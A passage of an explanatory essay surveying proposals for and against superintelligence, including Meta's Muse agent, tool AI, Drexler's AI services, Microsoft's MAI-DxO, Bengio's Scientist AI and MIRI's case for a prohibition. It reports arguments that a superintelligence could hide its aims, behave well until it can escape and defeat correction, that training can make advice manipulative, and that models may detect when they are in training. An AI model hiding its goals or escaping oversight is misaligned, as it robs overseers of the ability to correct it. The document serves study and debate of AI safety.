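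The user chooses the overall goal, and the agent works out the details from its record of what that user likes. Meta says that Muse can act on details a person has mentioned only once and can make suggestions without being asked. This helps when a request leaves a lot open, as the doctor's did, but the agent's guesses may be wrong or out of date. Meta also expects people to give the agent more access. Vishal Shah, its vice president of AI products, told Engadget in *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* that users have to get "more and more comfortable with giving it access to more".

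### Whether anyone could control it

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Future of Life Institute, doubts that Meta could control what it wants to build. Shortly before Zuckerberg's essay appeared, AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies at least three times. With those incidents in mind, Aguirre asked what made Meta think that it or anyone else "could control something exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Aguirre wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development and steer companies towards controllable tools.

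Zuckerberg answers that the agents would keep one another in check, especially if several companies trained models with different values. That could work if one agent misbehaved and the others were reliable. But millions of agents running on the same model would share its flaws and might all fail in the same way. Having several companies reduces this risk, though models trained by similar methods could still share flaws. Newton objects that Zuckerberg has turned a question about control into one about distribution. Zuckerberg confirmed in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* that centralisation worried him more than "any of the specific risks others are talking about".

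He also thinks that ordinary use will show whether agents are trustworthy. He uses "alignment" to mean that an agent shares its user's goals and values, rather than its maker's. He argues that people won't trust an agent that works against them, so if billions of people use and scrutinise their agents, companies must have solved alignment. Daly answers that billions of people used Facebook, and that "adoption only proves adoption". Users will notice if an agent books the wrong flight, but they may never notice slightly bad financial advice, and a superhuman agent's plans would be even harder to judge.

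Zuckerberg sees one serious threat to the balance of power. An AI system that improved itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same amount of electricity. If nobody else had the improvement, a system with 1 percent of the world's computing power could match everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta and others build enough computing power to keep up in self-improvement while devoting most of it to people's own goals. In this example, though, people could direct 99 percent of the world's computers and still have only half the effective power, so the balance would depend on how quickly the improvements reached everyone's agents.

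He also writes that any AI that improves itself is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals". This confuses working autonomously with choosing one's own goals. OpenAI's planned AI researcher would improve AI because its owners had told it to, however little they supervised the work. Zuckerberg thinks that even a system with its own goals need not be harmful, as long as people keep more power overall.

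### Loyal agents and absent owners

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ilya Sutskever raised a worry that applies even if every AI agent is perfectly loyal. He imagined everyone having an AI that earns money for them, argues for their needs in politics and sends back a short report, which they simply approve. Such a person, he said, "is no longer a participant", which is a precarious position. Political systems change, and someone who has stopped taking part may not be able to do much about it.

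People already delegate work to accountants and elected representatives and still take part in society. They understand roughly what these people do and can replace them. Meta's record of everything Muse has done and plans to do could give users similar oversight. But the owner in Sutskever's example also gets a report, and a report helps only if the owner can understand it and sometimes asks for something different.

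The loss also depends on what people delegate. Zuckerberg's agent orders the flour, and he and his daughter still do the baking. But in politics, people can change their minds by arguing with others, and someone whose agent does all the arguing may never discover that they were wrong.

Sutskever's solution, which he said he did not like, was for people to become partly AI through a brain implant much more advanced than today's. The AI's understanding would then pass directly to its owner, who would be fully involved again. No such implant exists, and it would give the agent far closer access to its owner than Muse has.

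Brandtzaeg sees a similar withdrawal in everyday life. People who used to ask a neighbour or a colleague for advice can now ask a chatbot without owing a favour in return. Brandtzaeg cites research linking heavy chatbot use with loneliness and less contact with other people. These links do not show which came first, since lonely people may turn to chatbots more. Brandtzaeg also accepts that an agent could be a lifeline for someone isolated.

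### What conversation adds

Muse is easy to direct because talking to it is like messaging another person. Someone with no technical training can start with a vague request, look at the result and ask for changes, and Muse can ask about anything the request left out. Users can also give it a name and choose how it communicates.

Conversation also makes it natural to treat the system as a partner, and Microsoft uses the same idea in its plans for AI companions. Brandtzaeg warns that an agent can simulate care without requiring its user to care in return. A user who thinks of the agent as a friend may also give it access they would refuse to a shopping program.

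Fluent conversation is poor evidence of superhuman ability. The language models of 2023 could chat well without being superhuman, and AlphaFold, which is superhuman at its one task, cannot hold a conversation.

Friendly initiative doesn't show that a system has aims of its own. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* reproduces a Meta promotional picture in which the agent points out that Halloween is coming and offers to order costumes. A friend might send the same message, but Muse sends it because Meta designed the product to make suggestions. Users also can't tell from the message whose interests it serves. Muse carries no advertising, but Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, told Axios that the company was exploring ways to make money from commerce.

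## Superhuman systems kept as tools

Meta's personal assistant is an agent, even though Zuckerberg calls it a tool. Some researchers instead want systems that are tools, or close to it, and think these could provide most of the benefits of superintelligence. Their proposals keep the superhuman ability but restrict the system's actions, the size of its tasks, the field it works in, or its capacity to have goals.

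### Displaying a plan without carrying it out

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known early proposal to keep superhuman systems as tools in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The institute was a nonprofit that hoped to work out how to give a superintelligent agent goals in harmony with people's. Karnofsky thought this approach was far too risky. He put the chance of disaster from switching on such an agent at more than 90 percent, even if 100 of the world's best experts had checked its design.

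He suggested building something more like Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and then displays the best one. The driver can change the settings or ignore the suggestion. Karnofsky called a general system of this kind a "tool" AI. It would work in two steps:

1. From the data it already has, it calculates which action would score highest on some measure.
2. It shows the user that action, its likely consequences and other actions that also score well.

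An agent would differ only in the second step:

1. It makes the same calculation.
2. It carries out the action.

A tool that only recommends actions could plan as well as an agent that carries them out. Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can separate choosing an action from taking it, they can leave out the instruction to act. IBM's Watson, which gave its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily have listed its top candidate answers with a score for each.

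Some people told him that a planner would have to act to collect data. He replied that it could treat its data as fixed and, if it needed more, report what to collect and why. It could also improve itself for a set number of rounds, and the result would be another tool.

*Tools versus agents*, a post about Karnofsky's distinction between the two, gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI might produce two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent that scored the first plan higher would carry it out, whereas a tool would show both plans to a person, who would reject the first.

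That safeguard works because anyone can see what is wrong with the first plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, pointed out in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that many superhuman plans would be much harder to judge. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a search tree of billions of possible move sequences. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, people may be unable to verify for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted. Anyone who approves such a plan is taking it on trust, so displaying it adds little safety.

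Yudkowsky thought that the obvious solution, asking for plans that people can understand, would create new problems, because the system would have to choose its explanations partly by predicting how the reader would respond. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells the patient that they will certainly die soon, because it predicts that they will then commit suicide. This would satisfy the request, since the disease would be gone at no cost.

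He also thought Karnofsky had made the planning sound too easy. No planner can examine every possible action, so its answer depends partly on the shortcuts it takes. People needed about 30 years of mathematics and programming to find a way to solve any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. Unlike a program that chooses a route, a planner that could outdo such efforts would have to do original research and write its own programs.

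People can often check a result without following the reasoning behind it, though Yudkowsky is right that seeing a plan isn't the same as checking it. A laboratory can make the protein and see how it folds, and a proof-checking program can verify a proof that is too long for anyone to read. This works when people can test a result safely before relying on it, so it helps much less with a plan to reorganise an economy, which a country may get to try only once.

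Karnofsky's account of the display step is also out of date. He saw no reason to expect trickery in Google Maps because programmers wrote its display step. Developers now train chat assistants partly on people's ratings, which affects both what an assistant recommends and how it presents the recommendation. This training can make a model persuasive even if nobody intended it.

### Many bounded services

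Karnofsky still imagined one very capable system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University and best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether anyone needs such a system and proposed "comprehensive AI services" instead. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, usually with a definite result and limits on time and computing.

Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, because people write about all of them, but each job would still be to turn one text into another. Drexler argues that training the system for quality and efficiency would make it concentrate on translating, because using computing power to protect itself or acquire resources would make it a worse translator.

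To match a general superintelligence, the services together would also have to handle tasks that nobody had planned for. Drexler therefore includes the service of developing new services. For a client with an unusual request, it might work like this:

1. One service interprets the request and asks the client about anything unclear.
2. Other services suggest designs, using models of what people approve of to rule out unacceptable ones.
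3. Development services build a system for the task and test it.
4. The client receives a stable product. Monitoring services watch how it performs, and developers use the feedback to produce the next version.

If this worked for every task, the collection would be as broad as a general superintelligence, although no single part would be.

AI research is also a set of tasks, including designing chips, writing benchmarks and searching for better network structures. Drexler reasons that if AI can gradually automate every human task, it can automate these too. The result would be Good's feedback loop, but spread across many systems, none of which has to redesign itself. Drexler thinks basic research could run quickly with little human guidance, but that developing a product would need much more, because developers have to find out what the client wants.

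His plan relies on separating learning from competence. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve problems brilliantly. Similarly, a trained system can stay competent after it stops learning, so developers can stop the training, test the result and release a version that doesn't change. Sutskever wants almost the opposite, a system that learns most of its skills on the job.

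Some services would give advice, which raises Yudkowsky's worry about explanations again. Drexler proposes scoring advice by how well it would work if the client followed it. Suppose plan A would cure 60 percent of patients but only 30 percent of doctors would adopt it, while plan B would cure 40 percent and 90 percent of doctors would adopt it. Under Drexler's rule, A scores higher, 60 to 40. If the score were instead the share of patients cured after doctors made their choice, B would score higher, 36 to 18, and the system could raise its score further by making its advice more persuasive. Drexler's rule removes that incentive, though he admits that competition may still favour systems whose messages appeal to people for bad reasons.

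Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, found much of this sensible but doubted that services could do everything people would want. A system planning a defence against nuclear attack would have few past examples to learn from, so it would need something like common sense about the whole world. According to Alexander, Drexler replied that a system with broad knowledge and the ability to learn as it goes could still provide a service. That may be true, but we can infer very little about how safe such a system is from calling it a service.

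Alexander also wondered whether agents might be easier to produce than services. Practice in simulated worlds could be a good way to train a general reasoner, but it resembles evolution and might produce drives as evolution did. Research also involves constantly choosing what to read, whom to ask and which part of a problem to tackle first. Systems that make those choices themselves may eventually outperform systems that don't.

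Drexler's plan also needs something to divide a big project into bounded tasks and combine the results. A person could do this, but would slow the project down. An AI service that did it for weeks without supervision would be much like the doctor's agent, however limited the other services were. Drexler accepts that people will want some agents. He expects powerful security services to exist before the most dangerous agents do, and hopes these services could contain them.

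Services could do harm even if none of them became an agent. Drexler lists crime, addictive applications and help for people who want to build dangerous agents. Alexander adds the AI researcher Paul Christiano's concern that AI will be better at increasing clicks or profits, which are easy to measure, than at giving people something of real value.

Alexander wrote in 2019 that there was no reason to build a single AI that both translated languages and played Go. Developers have since built general-purpose models that translate, write software and answer medical questions, so one model now has much of the breadth Drexler wanted to spread across many services. Drexler's separation of learning from use has held up better. Most models still keep the two separate, and a model asked for a translation still stops once it has produced one.

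### Superintelligence for one field

Microsoft proposes to limit both the domain a system works in and its freedom to act. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, accepts that a general superintelligence would keep improving itself, so people would have to keep containing and aligning it forever. He says nobody he has met has a reassuring answer about how to do that. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) therefore promises systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and have real restrictions on their autonomy. He expects these systems to be easier to control while still providing almost all the benefits.

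A system confined to one field would not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Two of Suleyman's three examples, medicine and clean energy, are each largely confined to one field. The third, an AI companion that would help everyone learn, get things done and feel supported, is almost as broad as Meta's personal assistant. Suleyman also concedes that companies building less safe systems may be able to move faster.

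His main evidence is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a medical AI system. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which chooses these cases because they are difficult and instructive. Each test began with two or three sentences about a patient. The AI system or doctor could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file revealed findings only on request, and made up plausible results for tests that weren't in the file. Another model graded the final diagnosis. The researchers calculated the cost of each diagnosis as $300 per visit plus the price of every test.

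MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One ranks the likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one looks for cheaper options and one checks for errors. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without MAI-DxO, OpenAI's o3 model treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and reached the wrong diagnosis. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

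| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors, on 56 of the cases | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 and a limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 and no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The results are impressive, but the doctors worked under severe restrictions. They could not use search engines, language models or any other online medical source, because the answers were on the internet. All 21 were generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience, and they worked alone. In normal practice, they could have looked things up, asked a colleague or referred the patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether the fair comparison is with one doctor or with a hospital team. Genewein and colleagues' standard would require a system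 to beat a far larger team.

The cases also included no healthy patients, so the study could not measure how often MAI-DxO would find a disease in someone who didn't have one.

Suleyman overstates MAI-DxO's advantage over doctors. The doctors averaged about 20 percent and the best got 41 percent, but he writes that human doctors "max out at about 20%". He also says doctors need many more expensive tests to reach that score, but the version of MAI-DxO that scored 85.5 percent cost more than twice as much per case as the doctors did. The version that cost less than the doctors scored about 80 percent, still four times their average.

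Most of MAI-DxO's medical skill comes from general-purpose models. With no budget limit, it raised o3's accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, although it cut the cost by about 40 percent. It helped weaker models more, and raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies. So the restriction to medicine comes from the program and instructions around the model. The model can still write software or plan a business, and anyone with access can use it without MAI-DxO. AlphaFold's restriction is much harder to remove because Google DeepMind trained the model only for its scientific task.

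MAI-DxO also decides which questions to ask and which tests to order during a case. A hospital could use it as a tool by having a doctor approve each test, but limiting a system to medicine does not ensure that a doctor approves its decisions.

### A system that explains the world without trying to change it

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, would allow a system to be superhuman in every field but not to have goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act in the world and the pursuit of goals. Their "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have very little ability to act and no goals.

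It has two main parts. The first, called a world model, takes in observations and proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain them, each with a probability. The second, an inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is correct. It does this by averaging over the theories:

P(answer) = Σ P(theory) × P(answer if that theory is true)

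Suppose several patients recover after taking a new drug. The world model assigns an 80 percent probability to the theory that the drug works and 20 percent to the theory that these patients would have recovered anyway. The next patient has a 90 percent chance of recovery if the first theory is true and 40 percent if the second is. The inference machine calculates the patient's overall chance of recovery as 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, which is 80 percent.

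Keeping the less likely theories matters most when they predict danger. If a theory with a 10 percent probability gives the drug a 50 percent chance of causing liver failure, it adds 5 percentage points to the risk. A system that kept only the most likely theory would leave those 5 points out of its estimate.

Bengio and colleagues expect, for several reasons, that neither part of the system would have a preference about what happens. For a given set of theories and probabilities, each question has one correct answer, so an ideal system could not choose an answer for its effects. Training would reward accuracy on existing data and ignore what people did with the answers. The system would also keep no memory between questions. If a prediction might influence events, as an election forecast could, users could ask what would happen if the system did not exist.

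A real neural network would only approximate the correct answers. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, which would make the system more accurate and safer. By contrast, they expect the risks of current AI to grow as it becomes more capable.

### LawZero's safety case

In June 2025, Bengio set up a nonprofit in Montreal called LawZero to build such a system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). LawZero's main result so far is a mathematical safety argument. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues now call the component that estimates probabilities the Predictor (*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, 2026). An "Explainer" suggests statements that could help with a hard question, such as the outline of a proof, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are to be true.

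Two features are supposed to keep the Predictor from having goals. The first is how its training data is labeled. Ordinary language models learn by imitating human writing, which is full of people pursuing their own aims. LawZero would label most of this text as something that somebody said, and would present as fact only such things as direct measurements and proven results. If someone claims on a web page that a diet cures cancer, the data would record only that the claim was made, and the Predictor would have to estimate whether it is true.

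The other feature, "consequence invariance", means that training never depends on what happens as a result of the Predictor's answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger this avoids with a footballer on Brazil's team who wants to predict the team's result correctly, and who could predict a defeat and then lose on purpose. A Predictor trained only on a fixed set of past data would never be rewarded for influencing events.

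A separate program decides whether to release each answer. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin:

1. The Predictor estimates that the procedure has a 55 percent chance of working.
2. It estimates the chance that releasing this figure would lead to one of the harms its designers have listed. In the example, this is 30 percent.
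3. It estimates the chance of the same harm if the user gets no answer.
4. If the difference is too large, the program withholds the answer.

Bengio and colleagues measure the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of harm. Suppose the risk of harm is 1 percent if the answer is withheld and 30 percent if it is released. Those risks correspond to odds of 1 to 99 and 3 to 7, so releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. The designers have to decide how large an increase to allow.

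The safety argument concerns whether training could accidentally produce a Predictor that lets serious harm through. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few possible Predictors would do this, and training would not reward it. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce one.

This argument is appealing because if a disaster required underestimates on 100 separate questions, and each happened independently half the time, the chance of all 100 would be less than one in a million trillion trillion. But a neural network's errors are often related. A single mistake, such as treating a family of chemicals as harmless, could lower the estimated risk on all 100 questions. The proof therefore depends on its assumption that dangerous patterns are rare, which researchers would have to test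 on a trained system.

The proof also doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing, or deliberate misuse. It measures safety by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data, so it gives no protection against a hazard that the data don't reveal. Most importantly, the paper specifies what the labelling of human text must achieve but gives no finished method for doing it. Deciding what counts as an established fact across all human writing could be one of the hardest parts of the project.

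LawZero researchers have also disturbed the internal activity of existing language models and found that the models could easily identify which sentence had been affected. Since some training methods cause similar disturbances, a model might be able to detect that it is in training. This is useful safety research, but it doesn't test the Predictor. Scientist AI doesn't exist yet, and LawZero is still describing what it expects the system to do.

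Even a perfect Predictor could become part of an agent. Someone could ask it which action would best achieve a goal, take that action, enter the results and ask again. Much the same loop turns a language model into an agent. Bengio and colleagues would rely on technical safeguards, security and law to prevent misuse of the Predictor.

They would also use Scientist AI to supervise agents that other people build. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes to install a software update. The Predictor would forecast the consequences, and independent checks and controls would then help keep the agent safe. Even if this worked, people would still have built an agent, with whatever goals it had. Since the Predictor has no moral preferences, people would also have to decide which harms it should look for.

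### What each proposal gives up

| Proposal | What it restricts | What it gives up | How the restriction could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Action: a person carries out the plan | Speed, and work with too many steps for a person to approve | People approve plans they can't check, or training makes the advice persuasive rather than sound |
| Comprehensive AI services | Task: each service has a limited job | A single system that learns as it works and handles a whole project | The service that coordinates the others becomes an agent, or some tasks need one broad, adaptable system |
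| Humanist superintelligence | Field, along with autonomy | Discoveries that depend on combining distant fields | Someone uses the general-purpose model without the restrictions, or the company defines the field too broadly |
| Scientist AI | Goals: the system only estimates what is true | Direct action, and answers that the guardrail withholds | Someone uses it to direct an agent, it misses a hazard, or training produces hidden goals after all |

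## The case against superintelligence as a goal

Some critics think companies could well succeed in building superintelligence, with disastrous results. Others think the idea is too confused to guide research, and that pursuing it takes money and attention away from more useful work. A person can believe both. The economist Daron Acemoglu signed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and he had earlier criticized the goal on other grounds. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) called the pursuit of autonomous systems that outperform people "both unproductive and dangerous". The two arguments rest on different evidence, and they partly conflict, because a government can't easily prohibit something that nobody can define.

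### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued with Karnofsky about tool AI in 2012, now makes his case together with Nate Soares. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the current name of the Singularity Institute. Their 2025 book is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and "it" means a superintelligence made with anything like present methods. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) makes much the same case, which runs as follows:

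1. AI won't stop at the human level. Soon after systems match people at most intellectual work, they will probably go far beyond them.
2. A superintelligence will pursue goals. Long, difficult tasks require a system to keep steering towards a result when something gets in the way, so training for success at them produces a system that behaves as if it wants things.
3. Its goals will be the wrong ones. Training favours behaviour that scores well, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour during training.
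4. The wrong goals would be lethal. Whatever the system was after, it could get more of it with extra energy and materials, and with nobody able to switch it off.
5. People would not get a second try. They correct an ordinary AI system by noticing what it does wrong and retraining it, but a superintelligence could hide its aims or defeat the correction.

MIRI uses the history of Go to support the claim about the human level. Within about a year, computers went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days of training, without using any human games. But unlike most jobs, Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise easily and every game gives it a definite result.

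In an online supplement to the book, *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to readers who point to the things AI still does badly. They argue that researchers are good at removing obstacles. For decades, programs struggled to tell a picture of a cat from a picture of a car, until a neural network made a sudden advance in 2012. In 2019, language models had trouble talking coherently. In July 2025, they named long-term memory and consistent planning as weak points, and expected the companies to find ways around those too. This forecast looks good so far, since agents now carry out some research tasks that would take a skilled person days. The supplement grants that important obstacles may remain and that nobody knows how long they would take to overcome.

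The claim about wrong goals is central to the argument. Developers adjust billions of numbers in an AI system until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its aims into it, and then have to infer from the behaviour what they have made. The book compares this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sweetness. This worked well enough while sweet things contained energy, but once people understood some chemistry, they invented sweeteners with no calories. The taste had never been a desire for energy, but nobody could have seen the difference before artificial sweeteners existed. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have many such tastes and to satisfy them in ways its developers never thought of.

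This argument gives strong reason to think that an AI system's aims won't exactly match the ones its developers intended, but weaker reason to think that the mismatch will be fatal. People eat sweeteners, but most still eat food and many still want children, so evolution's methods didn't fail completely. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence could change the world far more than people can, and that changing it to suit slightly wrong aims might leave no people in it. Whether that would happen depends on which aims are wrong and by how much, and nobody can yet measure either.

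The claim that people get only one try depends on how progress happens. If systems improve gradually, developers could catch bad aims in one that is clever enough to scheme but too weak to overpower people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that success with such a system would prove little, because a system has every reason to behave well until it can escape, and by definition nobody has tested one that can. They compare the problem to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair after launch. Bengio's Scientist AI is an attempt to avoid the problem by building a system with no goals.

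Few researchers are as confident as MIRI, but the case for stopping requires much less confidence. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, as saying he would tell governments there was a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. Hinton has also said he really thinks the risk is above 50 percent. More than eight billion people are alive, so even a 10 percent chance of extinction is as bad in expectation as the certain death of 800 million.

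### A prohibition with two conditions

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with two conditions for lifting it:

1. Scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably".
2. The public gives the plan its strong support, or "buy-in".

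The unusual mixture of signatories included the AI researchers Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed, as did Prince Harry, evangelical leaders and an AI adviser to the Pope. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 names.

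The campaign defined superintelligence in more than one way. A note published with the Statement describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but the definition in the press release requires only that it outperform all humans at "most" of them. A system that beat everyone at only 60 percent of cognitive tasks would meet the press release's definition but not the note's. On the day of the launch, Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) used a third definition, AI that is "vastly more capable than humans".

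Signatories also disagree about what they signed. Russell calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that a 2023 open letter requested. The text allows both readings because its prohibition has conditions, and could end in five years or never, depending on who judges whether a consensus exists. Most respondents to the AAAI survey opposed even halting AGI research until safety mechanisms were complete, so some researchers might declare the safety condition met long before MIRI would.

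The Future of Life Institute released a national poll of Americans with the Statement. It found that 64 percent wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agree that people can control it safely, and 73 percent wanted robust regulation. Only 5 percent supported the status quo, described as "fast, unregulated development" in a fuller version of the finding quoted in a comment on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025).

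The 64 percent figure is good evidence that most Americans want caution, though the question is easy to agree with, since few people would want an unsafe and uncontrollable machine. It also doesn't show how many would accept the drawbacks of a prohibition. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have subtracted the 5 percent from 100, but the remainder would include anyone who was unsure or who wanted fast development with some rules. The institute was also campaigning for the prohibition when it released the poll, so a similar result from an organisation with no stake in the answer would be stronger evidence.

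### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director and a critic of Meta's plans, had already proposed a more precise limit in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which reinterprets the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system can be high in one or two of these and remain manageable. He wants governments to stop companies from building systems that are high in all three, because that combination makes people so effective and would let machines replace them altogether.

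Under this scheme, a protein-structure predictor, a driverless car and a chat assistant are manageable because each is low in at least one of the three. An agent that could do a research director's whole job for months without supervision would exceed the scheme's limit.

Aguirre proposes four measures to hold it:

- Companies would have to measure and report the computing they use to train and run AI.
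- Governments would set hard caps on both, enforced partly by security features in the chips, like those in modern phones.
- Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had not been careless. Developers of more limited systems would get protection from it.
- The most capable systems would need extensive safety guarantees before anyone built or released them, with lighter rules for weaker or more specialised ones.

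Below the line, he wants companies to build "Tool AI". He thinks people could combine these tools into powerful systems and still oversee them. On the essay's website, Keep The Future Human, he writes that tools could provide "(almost) everything humanity wants". He doesn't rule out more independent systems forever, but he thinks humanity as a whole should decide whether to build them, once it knows how to build them safely.

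He also argues that some dangers would remain if Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong about AI's goals. Even if every superintelligence obeyed its owners perfectly, a handful of companies could take over much of the economy, and rival countries might go to war to stop one another from getting ahead.

Autonomy is the weak point, because it is the easiest of the three properties to change. Many people can write an ordinary program that turns a chat model into an agent. A general, superhuman model that only answers questions would be permitted, but someone might be able to make it autonomous in an afternoon. Caps on computing would have to limit such models before anyone did so, and would therefore also limit some of the tools that Aguirre wants. The Statement avoids this problem because its definition leaves out autonomy. However, it would forbid a superhuman system that only answered questions,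 such as a finished Scientist AI, until both conditions were met. Bengio signed the Statement even though he is trying to build Scientist AI.

### Whether a prohibition would work

Opponents of a prohibition say no government could enforce it, since researchers can work anywhere and every country would fear that a rival was cheating. Aguirre replies that training the largest models requires specialised chips, which only a handful of companies make, so inspectors would know where to look. This would make a prohibition easier to enforce than laws against software piracy.

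A cap on the computing used for training may not work for long. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues estimated that better software roughly triples the useful work done with the same amount of computing each year. Suppose a cap allowed only a hundredth of the computing needed to train a superintelligence. If software kept improving at that rate, the cap would no longer prevent the training after a little more than four years. Governments would have to keep lowering it or restrict research into better software, which is much harder for inspectors to monitor than chips. A cap on the computing used to run the systems would work better for a while, because it limits how many copies can work at once.

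Not every rival country has been racing to build AGI. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had recently said little about AGI and was pushing companies towards cheap, practical applications. This suggests that an agreement might be possible, although a government can change its policy, and practical applications need much the same chips as AGI.

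A prohibition would also give up whatever good superintelligence might do. If Amodei is right that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into a decade, stopping it would let many people die of diseases it might have cured. Several signatories answer that tools can cure diseases too. They are probably right about some diseases, as AlphaFold's usefulness suggests, but nobody knows how much of the promised progress needs a system that runs the whole project. The choice also depends on how long the prohibition lasts. If it lasts ten years and ends with a safe superintelligence, people lose ten years of benefits, which is a small loss compared with extinction but a very large one if the danger was never real.

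The remaining objection is that controls on AI put power in fewer hands. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise it against non-proliferation, a policy of keeping powerful AI to a few trusted organisations. According to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, they think such a policy creates dangerous single points of failure. If only three companies may run the best models, one theft, bad update or corrupt executive affects everyone. The objection is stronger against licensing than against prohibition, since under an effective prohibition no company would have a superintelligence to misuse. But today's leading companies would keep the strongest permitted systems, and whoever enforced the rules would need considerable powers over everyone's computers. Aguirre accepts that concentrated power is a concern, but argues that the race to superintelligence would concentrate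 it far more.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue more broadly that superintelligence is the wrong thing to think about. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades and under human control. They use "normal technology" to describe AI now, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it.

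Their forecast of slow change rests on stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model, and companies turn it into products. People and firms then decide to use them, and finally organisations and laws change to make good use of them. Faster invention speeds up only the first stage. A hospital can buy a diagnostic program in a week, but it may take years to work out who is liable for the program's mistakes and how to retrain the staff.

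Narayanan and Kapoor supported this with usage figures in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which followed that September. Nearly a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 to 12 percent in a year. These figures are from 2024 and 2025, and some organisations have adopted AI much faster since. OpenAI's researchers, for instance, already rely heavily on agents. But OpenAI makes the agents and has few outside rules to satisfy, so it can adopt them about as easily as any organisation could.

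### Intelligence and power

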